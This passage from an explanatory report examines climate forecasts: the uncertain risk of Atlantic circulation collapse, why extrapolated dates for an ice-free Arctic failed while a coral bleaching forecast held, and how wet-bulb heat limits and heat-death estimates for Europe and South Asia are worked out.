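Niklas Boers, who worked on this critique, found signs of instability in eight sets of temperature and salinity data in 2021, and he still thinks the circulation has moved closer to a possible tipping point. But he told Keating that early warning, in the sense of a prediction, "just doesn't work". Most specialists now seem to agree with him. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop at which 61 experts broadly agreed that such early-warning statistics are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. That removes the best-known argument for a collapse before 2046, though it doesn't prove the circulation is safe.

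### What the instruments show

Since 2004, a line of moored instruments called RAPID, between the Bahamas and the Canary Islands, has measured the flow directly. The flow has weakened by 0.9 sverdrups a decade, give or take 0.7, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *Latest RAPID data charts the weakening trend in the AMOC* (2025). The centre's scientists want measurements until at least 2034 before deciding whether the cause is climate change or natural variation.

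If that trend continued in a straight line, the circulation would carry about 14 sverdrups in 2046, or about 12 at the fast end of the margin of error. Researchers commonly use 6 sverdrups as the threshold for a collapsed circulation. A straight-line projection cannot rule out a sudden change, but the measurements so far don't show one.

Rahmstorf, who led some of the main research, thinks his colleagues are too cautious about the decline. Rahmstorf and Caesar (2026), in *The AMOC is weakening*, argue that many independent signs point to a slowdown. The sea south of Greenland has cooled over more than a century while almost all the rest of the ocean warmed, which is what models produce when the circulation slows. Changes in water density near Greenland and in deep-water temperatures near the equator suggest the circulation has weakened by roughly 2 sverdrups since the 1950s. Four mooring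 lines also show a steep fall in the deep flow along the western Atlantic, from 20 to 15 sverdrups at RAPID's latitude between 2004 and 2023. But ICCI's *Increasing Evidence of AMOC Weakening Across the North Atlantic* (2026) notes that the flow on the eastern side strengthened, so the total has changed less.

*Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre (2026)* offers a different reading of the long record. Experts at the June workshop disagreed most about whether the circulation has weakened since 1850, but they broadly agreed that it will weaken as the world warms.

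### Models that disagree about the next century

Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, made the strongest recent case against a collapse this century. They tested 34 climate models under two extremes, a quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a flood of fresh water into the North Atlantic. The circulation weakened by 20 to 81 percent over 90 years, The Independent reported, but it never stopped completely, because winds around Antarctica keep pulling deep water up and water must sink somewhere to replace it. That water could in principle sink in the Pacific instead, and in nearly all the models some began to, but too little for the Atlantic circulation to stop.

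Rahmstorf, blogging as Stefan (2025), complained in *How will media report on this new AMOC study?* that the paper's title and the press releases were confusing. His complaint was fair, because an 81 percent loss from today's 17 sverdrups would leave just over 3. A circulation that weak would hardly warm Europe, whatever scientists called it. Baker told Scientific American that "unlikely isn't impossible".

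Work published in 2026 makes the longer-term danger look larger. ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even "Moderate" Emissions* (2026) reports that researchers corrected models against ocean observations and projected that the currents would weaken by 42 to 58 percent by 2100 with moderate emissions. The uncorrected average was about 32 percent.

The speed of warming may matter more to the Atlantic circulation than its level. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026), van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra raised carbon dioxide at different rates in one climate model. The circulation survived 5.5°C of warming when carbon dioxide rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, because the deep ocean had time to adjust along with the surface. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the present rate, the circulation began to collapse at about 2°C of warming.

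In their model, the collapse began around 2060 on a realistic high-emissions path and around 2110 on a realistic medium-emissions path. But these dates depend on how much fresh water they added to the model. They thought its circulation was too stable, so they added enough to bring it close to collapse. With less than half as much, the circulation recovered on the medium-emissions path.

In 2025 Sybren Drijfhout led a study in which the Atlantic currents shut down after 2100 in many climate models. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks have since asked whether the currents collapse too easily in those models, some of which react too strongly to greenhouse gases and to falling aerosol pollution. They do not conclude that the models are wrong, and they would find the results very worrying if the models turned out to be right.

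Probabilities are even less certain than dates. *Constructing efficient score functions for rare event simulation in high-dimensional ocean-climate models (2026)* mentions an experiment in which the circulation collapsed in two of ten runs. That is a rate of 20 percent, but with so few runs the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 56 percent, even if the model is perfect. Rahmstorf now puts the chance of a shutdown above 50 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent, according to *Atlantic current system AMOC now looks far more likely to collapse*. He gave no date, so his estimate can't be used as a forecast for 2046. In 2021, the IPCC had medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

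### What a collapse would do, and when

A full collapse would cool northern Europe by more than greenhouse gases warm it. Keating describes a 2025 modelling study in which, with medium emissions, cold extremes approached −20°C in London and −48°C in Oslo as winter sea ice spread south. Southern Europe would have more drought. Another study found that arable farming would largely cease in Britain. In these respects, Schwartz and Randall's Siberian Europe was a reasonable description of what a full collapse would do, and their main mistake was expecting the changes to happen too quickly.

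The tropics matter more than Europe for a claim about most of humanity. If less heat crossed into the northern Atlantic, the tropical rain belt would shift south. The African and Asian monsoons could weaken, and those in the southern hemisphere could strengthen. More than half the world's people live in monsoon regions, and many of their harvests depend on the timing of the rain. In one model without global warming, the Amazon's wet and dry seasons swapped places. Research on what these changes would mean for people in poorer countries is still at an early stage.

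Northern Europe could feel effects sooner if the deep winter mixing failed before the rest of the circulation. This mixing stopped temporarily in the Labrador Sea, west of Greenland, between 2021 and 2023. In Drijfhout's 2025 study, it failed around mid-century in the models where the circulation later shut down. A lasting failure could cool the nearby ocean and disturb Europe's weather within a few decades. In 2025, Iceland's government declared a possible collapse of the circulation a national security concern, as Schwartz and Randall had urged Washington to do.

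The full effects would come much later. Even if the circulation tipped in 2037, the earliest year in the Ditlevsens' range, it would not shut down until about 2087 on the fastest timetable that Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks give.

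## Arctic summer ice and coral reefs: one forecast that failed and one that held

In Schwartz and Randall's scenario, most of the Arctic's floating ice disappears in summer by 2010. In December 2007 the oceanographer Wieslaw Maslowski, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, forecast at a scientific meeting in San Francisco that the Arctic Ocean could be free of summer ice by 2013. The Australian biologist Ove Hoegh-Guldberg made an equally alarming forecast about coral reefs in 1999, and it has held up well.

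### How the ice got an end date

Maslowski had good reasons to worry. Satellites had measured the area of the ice since 1979, but they gave little information about its thickness. In *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (2012), Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues reported that the ice in their model thinned by about 44 percent between 1979 and 2002, while its September area shrank by only 16 percent. A single warm summer can melt thin ice completely, so ice that looks stable from above may be close to disappearing. Maslowski also thought that global climate models underestimated the heat that ocean currents carry into the Arctic. In September 2007 the ice shrank to almost 40 percent below its 1979–2000 average, far below what most models had projected. According to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer, his forecast used data only up to 2004, so it did not include that record.

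But the date did not come from the physics in his model. As RealClimate's *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!* (2025) explains, he took the ice volumes that the model had calculated for past years and extended their trend in a straight line. The 2012 paper did the same with newer data. Resilience's *Death Spiral Watch* quotes its estimate that the Arctic lost 1,120 cubic kilometres of ice a year from 1996 to 2007, which left less than 9,000 in the autumn of 2007:

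9,000 km³ ÷ 1,120 km³ a year ≈ 8 years

Eight years from late 2007 is late 2015, so the first nearly ice-free summer would come in 2016. The paper gave a margin of three years either way. Maslowski told ThinkProgress, in *Arctic death spiral*, that by "ice-free" he meant a loss of more than 80 percent of the summer ice volume.

The paper said the estimate had "high uncertainty" and called it a lower bound on the date. Ahmed (2013) quoted this caveat in a Guardian blog post but opened by saying that the ice could go "84 years ahead of conventional model projections". Maslowski had sounded more certain in an August 2008 interview with The Observer, reposted by Common Dreams (2008), where he said that the thickness and extent of the ice together gave "a very clear indication" of ice-free summers within five years.

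Peter Wadhams, an ocean physicist at Cambridge, became the best-known advocate of an early date. He had once been more cautious, describing in Plus Magazine's *Ice-free Arctic within 20 years* a "new consensus view" that the summer ice had about two decades left. Carbon Brief's *Do we know when the Arctic will be sea ice free* reports that after the record low of 2012 he told The Scotsman the summer ice would be "all gone by 2015". He got this date by fitting an exponential curve, which falls ever faster, to ice volumes from PIOMAS, a University of Washington computer model that reconstructs the ice from observed weather. Bendell's *Deep Adaptation* later relied on Wadhams.

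### What Al Gore said

Critics of climate science usually attribute the failed forecast to former US vice president Al Gore. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture in December 2007, Gore cited one study estimating that the summer ice could be gone in less than 22 years and another warning that it could happen "in as little as 7 years". The second study was Maslowski's. Gore did say "could", and RealClimate calls this truthful reporting, but he presented the most extreme estimate available without telling his audience that most specialists doubted it.

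He went further at the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, where he cited a 75 percent chance that the Arctic would be ice-free in summer within five to seven years. Maslowski told The Times of London that he did not know where the figure came from and would never estimate a likelihood so exactly.

### Why a good fit gave a bad date

A simple example shows how a straight-line forecast can go wrong. Suppose warming removes 1 unit a year from an ice cap of 100 units, so the ice will vanish in year 100. Winds and currents also add or remove as much as 5 units in any given year.

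| Year | Ice with warming alone | Effect of winds and currents | Measured ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | +5 | 85 |
| 25 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 30 | 70 | −5 | 65 |
| 35 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
| 40 | 60 | +5 | 65 |

In year 30, a scientist with ten years of measurements sees the ice shrinking by 2 units a year. A straight line fits the data perfectly and reaches zero in the middle of year 62, almost four decades too early. Over the next ten years the measured ice doesn't shrink at all, and someone else could announce that the melting has stopped, even though the warming has continued at the same rate throughout.

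*Projections of an ice-free Arctic Ocean* (Jahn, Holland and Kay, 2024) calculates that September ice in the Arctic shrank by 170,000 square kilometres a year between 1996 and 2012, but by only 78,000 a year between 1979 and 2023. In recent years about 3.3 million square kilometres have typically remained. Most researchers call the Arctic ice-free when less than 1 million is left, because some thick ice north of Greenland and Canada will survive for years after the rest melts. The ice would reach that threshold in about 14 years at the faster rate and in nearly 30 at the slower one.

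Schweiger, Lindsay and Bitz, whose group produced the PIOMAS data, made this objection in April 2012, before the deadlines passed. They explained why nobody should extrapolate the data to zero. They had no doubt that the loss was real, since their own model showed a 75 percent fall in September ice volume between 1979 and 2011. But thin ice grows faster in winter than thick ice, which slows the decline as the ice thins. Onshore winds also pile up thick ice along northern Greenland. The volume curve should therefore flatten near the end instead of steepening like an exponential one.

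S-shaped curves did not give reliable dates for the end of summer ice either. Schweiger and colleagues fitted them to the years 1979 to 2011 in several runs of one climate model. The runs had the same physics and greenhouse gases and differed only in their simulated weather, yet the curves gave vastly different end dates. Thirty years of data might not be enough to separate the effect of warming from natural swings.

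At a Royal Society workshop in 2014, the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt asked whether Wadhams's curve had any physical basis. Schmidt recalls on RealClimate that the answer was no, and that Wadhams still expected the ice to disappear in 2015. The same method gave very different dates when applied to the ice's area instead of its volume.

Mark Serreze of the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) was less dismissive. He said in 2007 that it would not surprise him if Maslowski proved right, though he warned that "the luck of the draw" could slow the loss for a few years, according to Amos, in *Arctic summers ice-free 'by 2013'*. Curve-fitting also worked at times over short periods. *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions* (dana1981, 2011) describes a blogger who used a curve to predict a September 2010 extent of 4.78 million square kilometres, close to the actual 4.81 million. But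 predicting the next point on a curve is much easier than predicting where it will end, because natural swings have little time to change direction.

A few scientists bet money on their doubts. Joe Romm, who wrote the ThinkProgress article, bet $1,000 against James Annan, William Connolley and Brian Schmidt that by the end of 2020 the minimum extent would drop below 10 percent of its 1979–2000 average, or roughly 0.7 million square kilometres. Romm lost. The lowest extent on record is still the 3.41 million square kilometres reached in September 2012.

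### The ice since then

In 2026, Arctic sea ice reached its minimum on September 12, at 4.60 million square kilometres. NSIDC's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026) reports that the 20 lowest minimums in the satellite record all occurred in the last 20 years. Yet Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) reports no significant trend since 2007. The typical minimum is now 34 percent below the early 1980s average, and most of that loss had happened by 2007. That summer was cool and stormy over the Arctic Ocean, despite near-record heat worldwide.

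Such a pause can happen while warming is still affecting the ice. In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, England, Polvani and colleagues (2025) examined large sets of climate model runs and found that nearly 20 percent lost as little September ice as the real Arctic did between 2005 and 2024, despite rising greenhouse gases. In most of the models, natural swings offset much of the loss that warming would have caused. Almost half of the simulated pauses lasted another five years, and a quarter lasted another ten. Afterward, the ice tended to shrink faster than usual as it returned to the long-term trend.

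Winter ice may have already resumed its decline. *Record low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea ice* (Chan, 2026) found that the record lows in 2025 and 2026 made the downward winter trend statistically significant again.

According to current climate model projections, the first ice-free September will probably come by 2050 and could come in the 2020s or 2030s. Natural climate swings alone make the date uncertain by about 20 years, an uncertainty that Jahn and colleagues call irreducible. A single ice-free day would probably come first. ICCI's *First Ice-free Day in Arctic Ocean will Occur with Multiple Compounding Events* (2024) describes a study that found this day most likely to come 7 to 20 years after conditions like those of 2023, or between 2030 and 2043.

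Jahn and colleagues estimate that an ice-free September becomes likely at 1.8°C of warming. If long-term warming reaches 2.0°C to 2.2°C by the end of 2046, as recent trends suggest, the Arctic will more likely than not have had at least one ice-free September by then. Maslowski would then have forecast the event correctly but dated it decades too early. Older climate models had projected too late a date. In 2013 *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* pointed out that the rapid ice losses did not fit projections from just a few years earlier, which had put the date at 2070 or later.

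An ice-free summer would harm seals and polar bears and expose Arctic coasts to larger waves. It would also speed up warming, because open water absorbs more sunlight than ice. But it would not be a tipping point in the usual sense, because in the more complex models the ice returns within several years if the air cools again.

### Corals and a limit on heat

Reef-building corals are animals that get most of their food from algae living in their tissue. When the water stays too warm for too long, the algae start to damage the corals, which expel them and turn white, or bleach. Bleached coral can recover if the water cools within weeks, but it often starves if the heat lasts longer.

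Hoegh-Guldberg published his forecast in 1999, a year after the first global bleaching event. He compared past bleaching with sea temperatures to find the temperature at which corals in each of several regions had bleached. The thresholds varied by region because corals in the warm north of the Great Barrier Reef, for example, tolerate more heat than those in the cooler south. He then counted how often sea temperatures would cross each threshold in four runs of three climate models, with greenhouse gases rising through the twenty-first century.

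He concluded that events as severe as the one in 1998 would probably become common within 20 years, and that within a few decades most reefs would exceed their limits every year. He assumed that corals would not adapt fast enough to raise their thresholds much.

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) uses a similar approach to monitor reefs today. It measures how far the water rises above the normal temperature of the hottest month and for how long:

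degree heating weeks = sum over 12 weeks of all weekly excesses of at least 1°C

Four weeks at 2°C above the normal peak give a score of 8. Bleaching usually begins at about 4, and many corals die at 8 or more. After extreme heat in 2023, NOAA added new alert levels to its scale, and the highest starts at 20.

By this measure, each global event has been larger than the one before:

| Global bleaching event | Share of the world's reef area with enough heat to cause bleaching |
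|---|---|
| 1998 | 21% |
| 2010 | 37% |
| 2014–2017 | 68% |
| January 2023 to March 2025 | 84% |

These figures measure heat, and not every reef that got hot enough bleached. But surveys in the water also support the forecast. A 2018 study of 100 reefs, led by the Australian biologist Terry Hughes, found that the typical gap between severe bleachings had shrunk to about six years, from 25 to 30 years in the early 1980s. The Great Barrier Reef had mass bleaching in 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025.

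The word "commonplace" is vague, which made the forecast easier to fulfil than one with a single date. Still, any reasonable definition would cover two global bleaching events in ten years, each affecting at least three times as much reef as in 1998. The prediction of bleaching every year remains unproven for most reefs.

Reefs can also regrow coral after a die-off. The Global Coral Reef Monitoring Network, which combines surveys from many countries, estimated that the 1998 bleaching event killed 8 percent of the world's coral and that the total had recovered by 2009. The world lost 14 percent of its coral between 2009 and 2018. Parts of the Great Barrier Reef had record coral cover in 2024, mostly fast-growing species that die easily in heat, but cover fell steeply the next year.

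The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by about 160 scientists led from the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water reefs were already passing their tipping point. It put the threshold at about 1.2°C of long-term warming (range 1.0°C to 1.5°C). The world has now warmed by about 1.4°C to 1.5°C. Some reef scientists thought the conclusion was overstated. Peter Mumby of the University of Queensland accepted that reefs were declining but argued that corals could adapt and that some reefs might survive even 2°C.

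The current El Niño will test both views. All four global bleaching events happened during or near an El Niño, and this one is the strongest on record. Hausfather reports forecasts that central Pacific temperatures will peak at around 4°C above normal this winter. The heat usually spreads through the tropics over the following months, so many reefs will probably suffer most in 2027.

### Why the reef forecast did better

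Hoegh-Guldberg based his forecast on a temperature limit that biologists could check by heating corals in tanks, and on climate models that projected average warming fairly well. He did not fit a curve to the number of bleaching reports, which had risen steeply since the early 1980s, partly because more people were looking. Such a curve could have given almost any date for the end of the reefs.

Natural swings in climate also affected the two forecasts differently. A reef can bleach in one hot season, so an El Niño in a warming ocean helped fulfil the coral forecast, and cooler years between events did not refute it. Maslowski's date required about ten years of rapid ice loss to continue without a break, so a few cool summers were enough to make it wrong.

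### What reef loss has done to people so far

The tipping points report estimates that nearly a billion people, about one in eight, depend on reefs in some way. This figure measures exposure, and it includes people whose homes are sheltered from waves by a reef as well as families who eat reef fish every day. Even if losing the reefs ruined all their lives, that alone could not make most of the world dystopian on the strict reading.

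Bleaching in 1998 killed more than 90 percent of the live coral around the inner islands of the Seychelles. Nine of the 21 reefs monitored there later turned into beds of seaweed. James Robinson of Lancaster University and his colleagues examined two decades of fishing records and found in 2019 that total catches had held steady or grown. Rabbitfish and other plant-eaters thrived on the seaweed. But catches became less predictable, and some boats did much better than others. Meanwhile the country grew richer, and the World Bank classified it as a high-income economy in 2015.

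The Seychelles may have been lucky to have a small population and large earnings from tourism and tuna, neither of which depends entirely on living coral. Poorer fishing communities in Indonesia, the Philippines or the Pacific have fewer alternatives. A 2021 study led by Tyler Eddy, a fisheries scientist in Canada, found that the world's catch of reef fish peaked in 2002 and has fallen since, even though people have been fishing harder. Overfishing and pollution have contributed to the decline along with heat, so it is difficult to say how much hunger or lost income bleaching has caused.

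A dead reef still protects the coast by breaking waves until storms and burrowing animals wear it down, which can take years or decades. Much of the flooding caused by the bleaching of the 2020s may therefore come in the 2030s and 2040s, when the sea will also be higher.

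## Deadly heat in South Asia, the Gulf and Europe

There is a limit to the heat people can stand, which is the basis for a popular forecast that large populated regions will become too hot to live in within decades. In 2015 the climate modellers Jeremy Pal and Elfatih Eltahir projected that, with very high emissions, the worst summer days in Persian Gulf cities such as Dubai and Doha would pass that limit between 2071 and 2100. Some headlines misreported this projection about a few days as a forecast that nobody could survive in the region.

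Physiologists have since found that heat becomes dangerous at lower temperatures than Pal and Eltahir assumed, which seems to mean that deadly heat will arrive sooner. But the places that come closest to their limit have often reported few deaths, and tens of thousands of people have died in European summers that never came near it.

### How the body sheds heat

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and must shed all of it. Blood carries the heat from the core, at about 37°C, to the skin, which must stay cooler for heat to keep flowing outward. The skin loses heat to cooler air and through evaporating sweat. Once the air is hotter than the skin, which is around 35°C, the air warms the body and only sweat can cool it.

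Sweat evaporates poorly in humid air, so temperature alone is a bad guide to danger. Wet-bulb temperature takes humidity into account. It is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth in moving air, and it shows how far evaporation can cool a surface. In saturated air it equals the ordinary temperature, and in drier air it is lower. At sea level, with pressures in kilopascals, the relation is roughly:

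vapour pressure of the air = saturation pressure at the wet-bulb temperature − 0.067 × (air temperature − wet-bulb temperature)

Take an afternoon at 40°C with 50 percent humidity. Saturated air at 40°C has a vapour pressure of 7.4, so this air has half that, or 3.7. A wet-bulb temperature of 30.5°C, where the saturation pressure is 4.37, fits the equation:

4.37 − 0.067 × (40 − 30.5) ≈ 3.7

At 40°C, the wet-bulb temperature is only about 22°C at 20 percent humidity and reaches 35°C at about 72 percent humidity.

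Sherwood and Huber (2010) proposed that last figure as the limit in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*. If the skin and the wet-bulb temperature are both at 35°C, the body can't lose heat, however much a person sweats or drinks. They thought that about six hours of this would kill. They called their limit generous because it applied to someone naked, soaked and resting in the shade in a gale. They estimated that the world would have to warm by about 7°C before any region regularly passed the limit, and by 11°C to 12°C before most people lived in such places.

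### Why the danger starts below 35°C

A team at Pennsylvania State University was the first to test the limit on people. Healthy young adults did the equivalent of light chores in a heated chamber while the researchers looked for the conditions in which their core temperature began to rise without levelling off. *Evaluating the 35C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2022) reports that in humid heat this happened at an average wet-bulb temperature of 30.55°C, and below 35°C for every volunteer. The 40°C afternoon in the example above is therefore right at the limit for a healthy young person doing light chores.

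*Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024) explains the gap. The volunteers' skin warmed to between 36°C and 38.5°C, so heat left the core less easily. Sweating also levels off even when the body needs more of it, and clothes slow evaporation. In very hot, dry air the limit is lower still, because the air heats the body faster than sweat can cool it.

Passing the laboratory limit is dangerous but doesn't kill within minutes, because core temperature rises slowly. A person who finds a cool room after two hours will usually recover. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, used a US Army model to estimate the conditions in which core temperature would reach 38°C within six hours. For minimal activity at 95 percent humidity, the threshold was an air temperature of 34°C, which is a wet-bulb temperature of about 33°C. The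 laboratory volunteers also came from a mild climate, and people who live with heat sweat more efficiently.

Older adults tolerate less heat. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat in a changing climate* (Vanos et al., 2023) puts their survival limit between 21.9°C and 33.7°C wet-bulb, with the lowest values in dry heat. Phoenix, Arizona, reached 110°F (43°C) on 31 consecutive days in the summer of 2023, but the air was so dry that the city never came close to 35°C wet-bulb. Even so, *Phoenix's July 2023 heat wave never came close to the 35°C wet-bulb* (Brown, 2026) describes an estimate that people over 65 in direct sun would have faced deadly heatstroke conditions in 24 percent of six-hour periods. Most older residents survived because they did not spend six hours in the sun. The county that includes Phoenix, with about 4.5 million people, confirmed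 645 heat deaths that year.

### Where people have already passed the limit

In *The emergence of heat and humidity too severe for human tolerance*, Raymond, Matthews and Horton (2020) searched weather-station records from 1979 to 2017. They found two stations that had recorded wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C on several days, usually for only an hour or two. Extreme humid heat more than doubled in frequency over the period, and the worst of it occurred in South Asia, around the Persian Gulf and along the Gulf of California.

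Longer spells above the laboratory limit are also uncommon. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* (Powis, Byrne and colleagues, 2023) found at least one six-hour spell between 1970 and 2020 at 357 stations, about 4 percent of those examined. The number of spells a year roughly doubled, but the number of stations recording them did not clearly grow. So far this heat has mostly affected people who are used to it.

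In the spring of 2022 the Pakistani city of Jacobabad reached a wet-bulb temperature of 33.6°C, according to Scientific American. Soon after that heatwave, officials in India and Pakistan had reported only 90 deaths. The European heatwave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 each killed more than 50,000 people, although wet-bulb temperatures in the affected regions never passed 28°C. Officials in South Asia undoubtedly missed many deaths, but the region's population is also much younger and knows how to live with heat. The physiological limit therefore poorly predicts how many people a heatwave will kill.

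### Hours of dangerous heat at 2°C

If recent trends continue, long-term warming will be 2.0°C to 2.2°C at the end of 2046. In *Greatly enhanced risk to humans*, Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023) used 12 climate models to calculate how many hours a year cities would spend above the laboratory limit at several levels of warming.

| Region | City | Hours a year at 1.5°C | At 2°C | At 3°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
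| South Asia | Lahore | 70 | 147 | 447 |
| | Delhi | 16 | 39 | 171 |
| | Dhaka | 6 | 17 | 85 |
| | Mumbai | 0 | 0.2 | 6 |
| Persian Gulf | Dammam | 108 | 224 | 475 |
| | Dubai | 32 | 118 | 384 |
| | Basra | 4 | 10 | 39 |
| West Africa | Niamey | 2 | 6 | 82 |
| | Lagos | 0.4 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Eastern China | Shanghai | 7 | 19 | 101 |
| | Beijing | 4 | 14 | 55 |

South Asia has by far the most people at risk, since about 2.2 billion will live in India and the Indus valley by 2050. Lahore would spend the equivalent of 18 eight-hour days above the limit, while Mumbai, which the sea keeps cooler, would hardly reach it. Dammam, on the southern shore of the Persian Gulf, has the longest exposure in the table, and Dubai ranks third at 2°C, behind Lahore. But far fewer people live in the region, about 60 million in all the Gulf monarchies. West Africa has few hours above the limit until warming passes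 2°C, when they rise steeply. Eastern China, with about a billion people, falls between West Africa and the Indus valley.

Worldwide, Vecellio and colleagues calculate 86 billion person-hours a year above the limit at 2°C of warming, and four times as many at 3°C. The 2°C total averages less than ten hours per person for a population of about nine billion. At most 1.5 billion people could have 56 hours or more, the equivalent of seven eight-hour days. The real number must be lower, because people in places like Lahore would have much more than 56 hours each.

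These figures depend heavily on the choice of limit. With Sherwood and Huber's 35°C limit, exposure at 2°C of warming falls from 86 billion person-hours to 21 million, about 4,000 times less. Lower limits produce far larger numbers, which is why projections such as Spratt and Dunlop's, which put more than half of humanity under lethal heat, can differ so much from the table. Vecellio and colleagues also left out sunshine, which would increase the danger, and acclimatisation, which would reduce it.

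Europe barely appears in those results at 2°C, but Powis and colleagues found a larger risk by extending trends at weather stations. They estimated that six-hour spells above the limit would occur more than once a century at about 3 percent of European stations with 1°C of warming, and at 24.5 percent with 2°C. Extending a trend can mislead, as it did with Arctic ice, but climate models have underestimated how fast Europe's hottest days are warming.

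### How researchers count heat deaths

Few death certificates mention heat. Heat mostly kills by straining the heart, lungs and kidneys, so a doctor may correctly record a heart attack that would not have happened on a cooler day. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, and they have two main ways to do it.

Health agencies can compare the number of people who died during a heatwave with the number they would normally expect at that time of year. This needs prompt, complete death records, and an epidemic in the same weeks can distort the result. Epidemiologists can also use years of daily records to work out how the risk of death changes with temperature in each city. They then apply that relationship to a particular summer:

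heat deaths = all deaths × (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

If 120 people die in a city on a day when heat makes the risk of death 1.2 times normal, heat caused 120 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2 = 20 of the deaths. This method works before all the records are available, but it assumes that people respond to heat as they did in the past.

Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, applied it to western Europe's hottest summer on record. They estimate that heat killed 50,391 people between June and August in 854 cities with 173 million residents. When they lowered the temperatures to the level expected without human-caused warming, the estimate fell by about 32,600 deaths, or 65 percent. In the most intense two weeks the share was 57 percent, because that heatwave would have been deadly even without the warming.

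Researchers at ISGlobal, a health institute in Barcelona, use a similar method for 32 whole countries. The two series cover different populations and months, so their figures can be compared only within each column.

| Summer | 32 countries, June to September | 854 cities, June to August |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 67,900 | 29,000 |
| 2023 | 50,800 | No estimate |
| 2024 | 62,800 | No estimate |
| 2025 | No estimate | 24,400 |
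| 2026 | No estimate | 50,400 |

*European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves* (Beament, 2026) gives 28,000 deaths for the same cities in 2003, the previous benchmark for a terrible summer. The cities contain about 40 percent of their countries' population, so the full toll for 2026 was certainly higher. Death records support this, with provisional counts already showing more than 30,000 excess deaths by August, according to Gulf News' *Europe’s summer heatwaves linked to more than 30,000 excess deaths* (2026).

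In the 2026 estimate, about 45 percent of those killed by heat were 85 or older, and fewer than 2 percent were between 20 and 44. Since roughly 1 percent of Europeans die each year, heat accounted for about 3 percent of the year's deaths in those cities. If every summer were this deadly, life expectancy would be a few months lower at most, whereas COVID-19 cut it by about a year across the European Union.

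### India's missing deaths and the world total

India's figures are much less reliable. The health ministry counted fewer than 400 heatstroke deaths in 2024, while HeatWatch, an Indian non-profit, found 733 in news reports from 17 states. Both counts miss deaths that nobody linked to heat. Doctors certify the cause of less than a quarter of India's registered deaths, and many people die at home. A 2024 study led by Jeroen de Bont of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden used deaths from all causes instead and attributed about 1,100 a year to heatwaves in ten cities. Nobody has a reliable national figure, so India's low official counts are not evidence that its people have adapted.

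Lancet Countdown's *2025 Report* (2025), an annual review of climate and health, estimates that heat killed an average of 546,000 people a year worldwide between 2012 and 2021, a rate per person 23 percent higher than in the 1990s. WHO's *Climate change is a growing health emergency, Lancet Countdown warns* (2026) reports that the latest edition, by 146 experts, found heat deaths and other climate risks rising faster than a decade ago. Even so, heat contributes to only about 1 percent of all deaths, as *The physiology of survival* (Foster, Meade and Matthews, 2025) notes.

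### Deaths from cold

Cold kills many more people than heat. A 2021 study led by Qi Zhao attributed about 4.6 million deaths a year worldwide to cold and 490,000 to heat. In the 854 European cities, cold caused about 204,000 deaths a year between 2000 and 2019, four times the heat toll in the record summer of 2026.

Most of these people died on ordinary chilly days, when blood pressure rises and infections spread, rather than by freezing. Researchers disagree about how many of these excess winter deaths warmer weather would prevent. Zhao's figures for Africa are also weak because the study had almost no African death records.

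Warming has probably saved more people from cold than it has killed with heat so far. Between the early 2000s and the late 2010s, cold's share of the world's deaths fell by about 0.5 percentage points while heat's rose by 0.2, though better heating and medicine may explain part of the fall. But as warming continues, the benefit shrinks and the harm grows faster. Pierre Masselot, who worked on the 2026 estimate, projected in 2025 that extra heat deaths in European cities would outnumber the lives saved from cold unless people adapted much more than they have. The balance also differs by place, and farm workers in Sindh don't benefit from milder winters in Sweden.

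### Air conditioning and warnings

The best evidence for adaptation comes from the United States. The economist Alan Barreca and colleagues found that very hot days there became about 75 percent less deadly over the twentieth century, and that home air conditioning could account for nearly all of the improvement after 1960. A 2020 study by Francesco Sera and colleagues found that heat deaths had fallen in Canada, Japan, Spain and the United States, but that wider use of air conditioning explained only 14 to 20 percent of the decline. Better health care, housing and habits presumably explain much of the rest.

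Warnings also help, and they cost little. In May 2010 a heatwave killed about 1,300 people in the Indian city of Ahmedabad. The city then trained medical staff, sent out alerts and opened places to cool down. Researchers estimated that the plan prevented about 1,200 deaths a year, with a wide margin of error. France set up a warning system after the disaster of 2003. Another severe heatwave in 2006 killed about 2,100 people, compared with the 6,500 deaths expected from earlier experience.

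*Mass Heat Wave Deaths in Europe Show Climate Extremes Are Outpacing Adaptation* (Berwyn, 2026) reports experts' warnings that preparations are falling behind. The 2026 death toll supports those warnings, but adaptation has still saved many lives. ISGlobal researchers estimated that Europe's heat deaths in 2023 would have been 80 percent higher if people had remained as vulnerable as they were at the start of the century.

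The pilgrimage to Mecca shows how well protection from heat can work and what happens to people without it. Saudi Arabia added shade, water sprays and air-conditioned tents, and *Escalating climate-related health risks for Hajj pilgrims to Mecca* reports that heatstroke cases fell by about three quarters even as the city warmed. In June 2024, when temperatures passed 50°C, about 1,300 pilgrims died. Saudi officials said more than four fifths had no permit. Many had walked long distances in the sun without access to the official tents.

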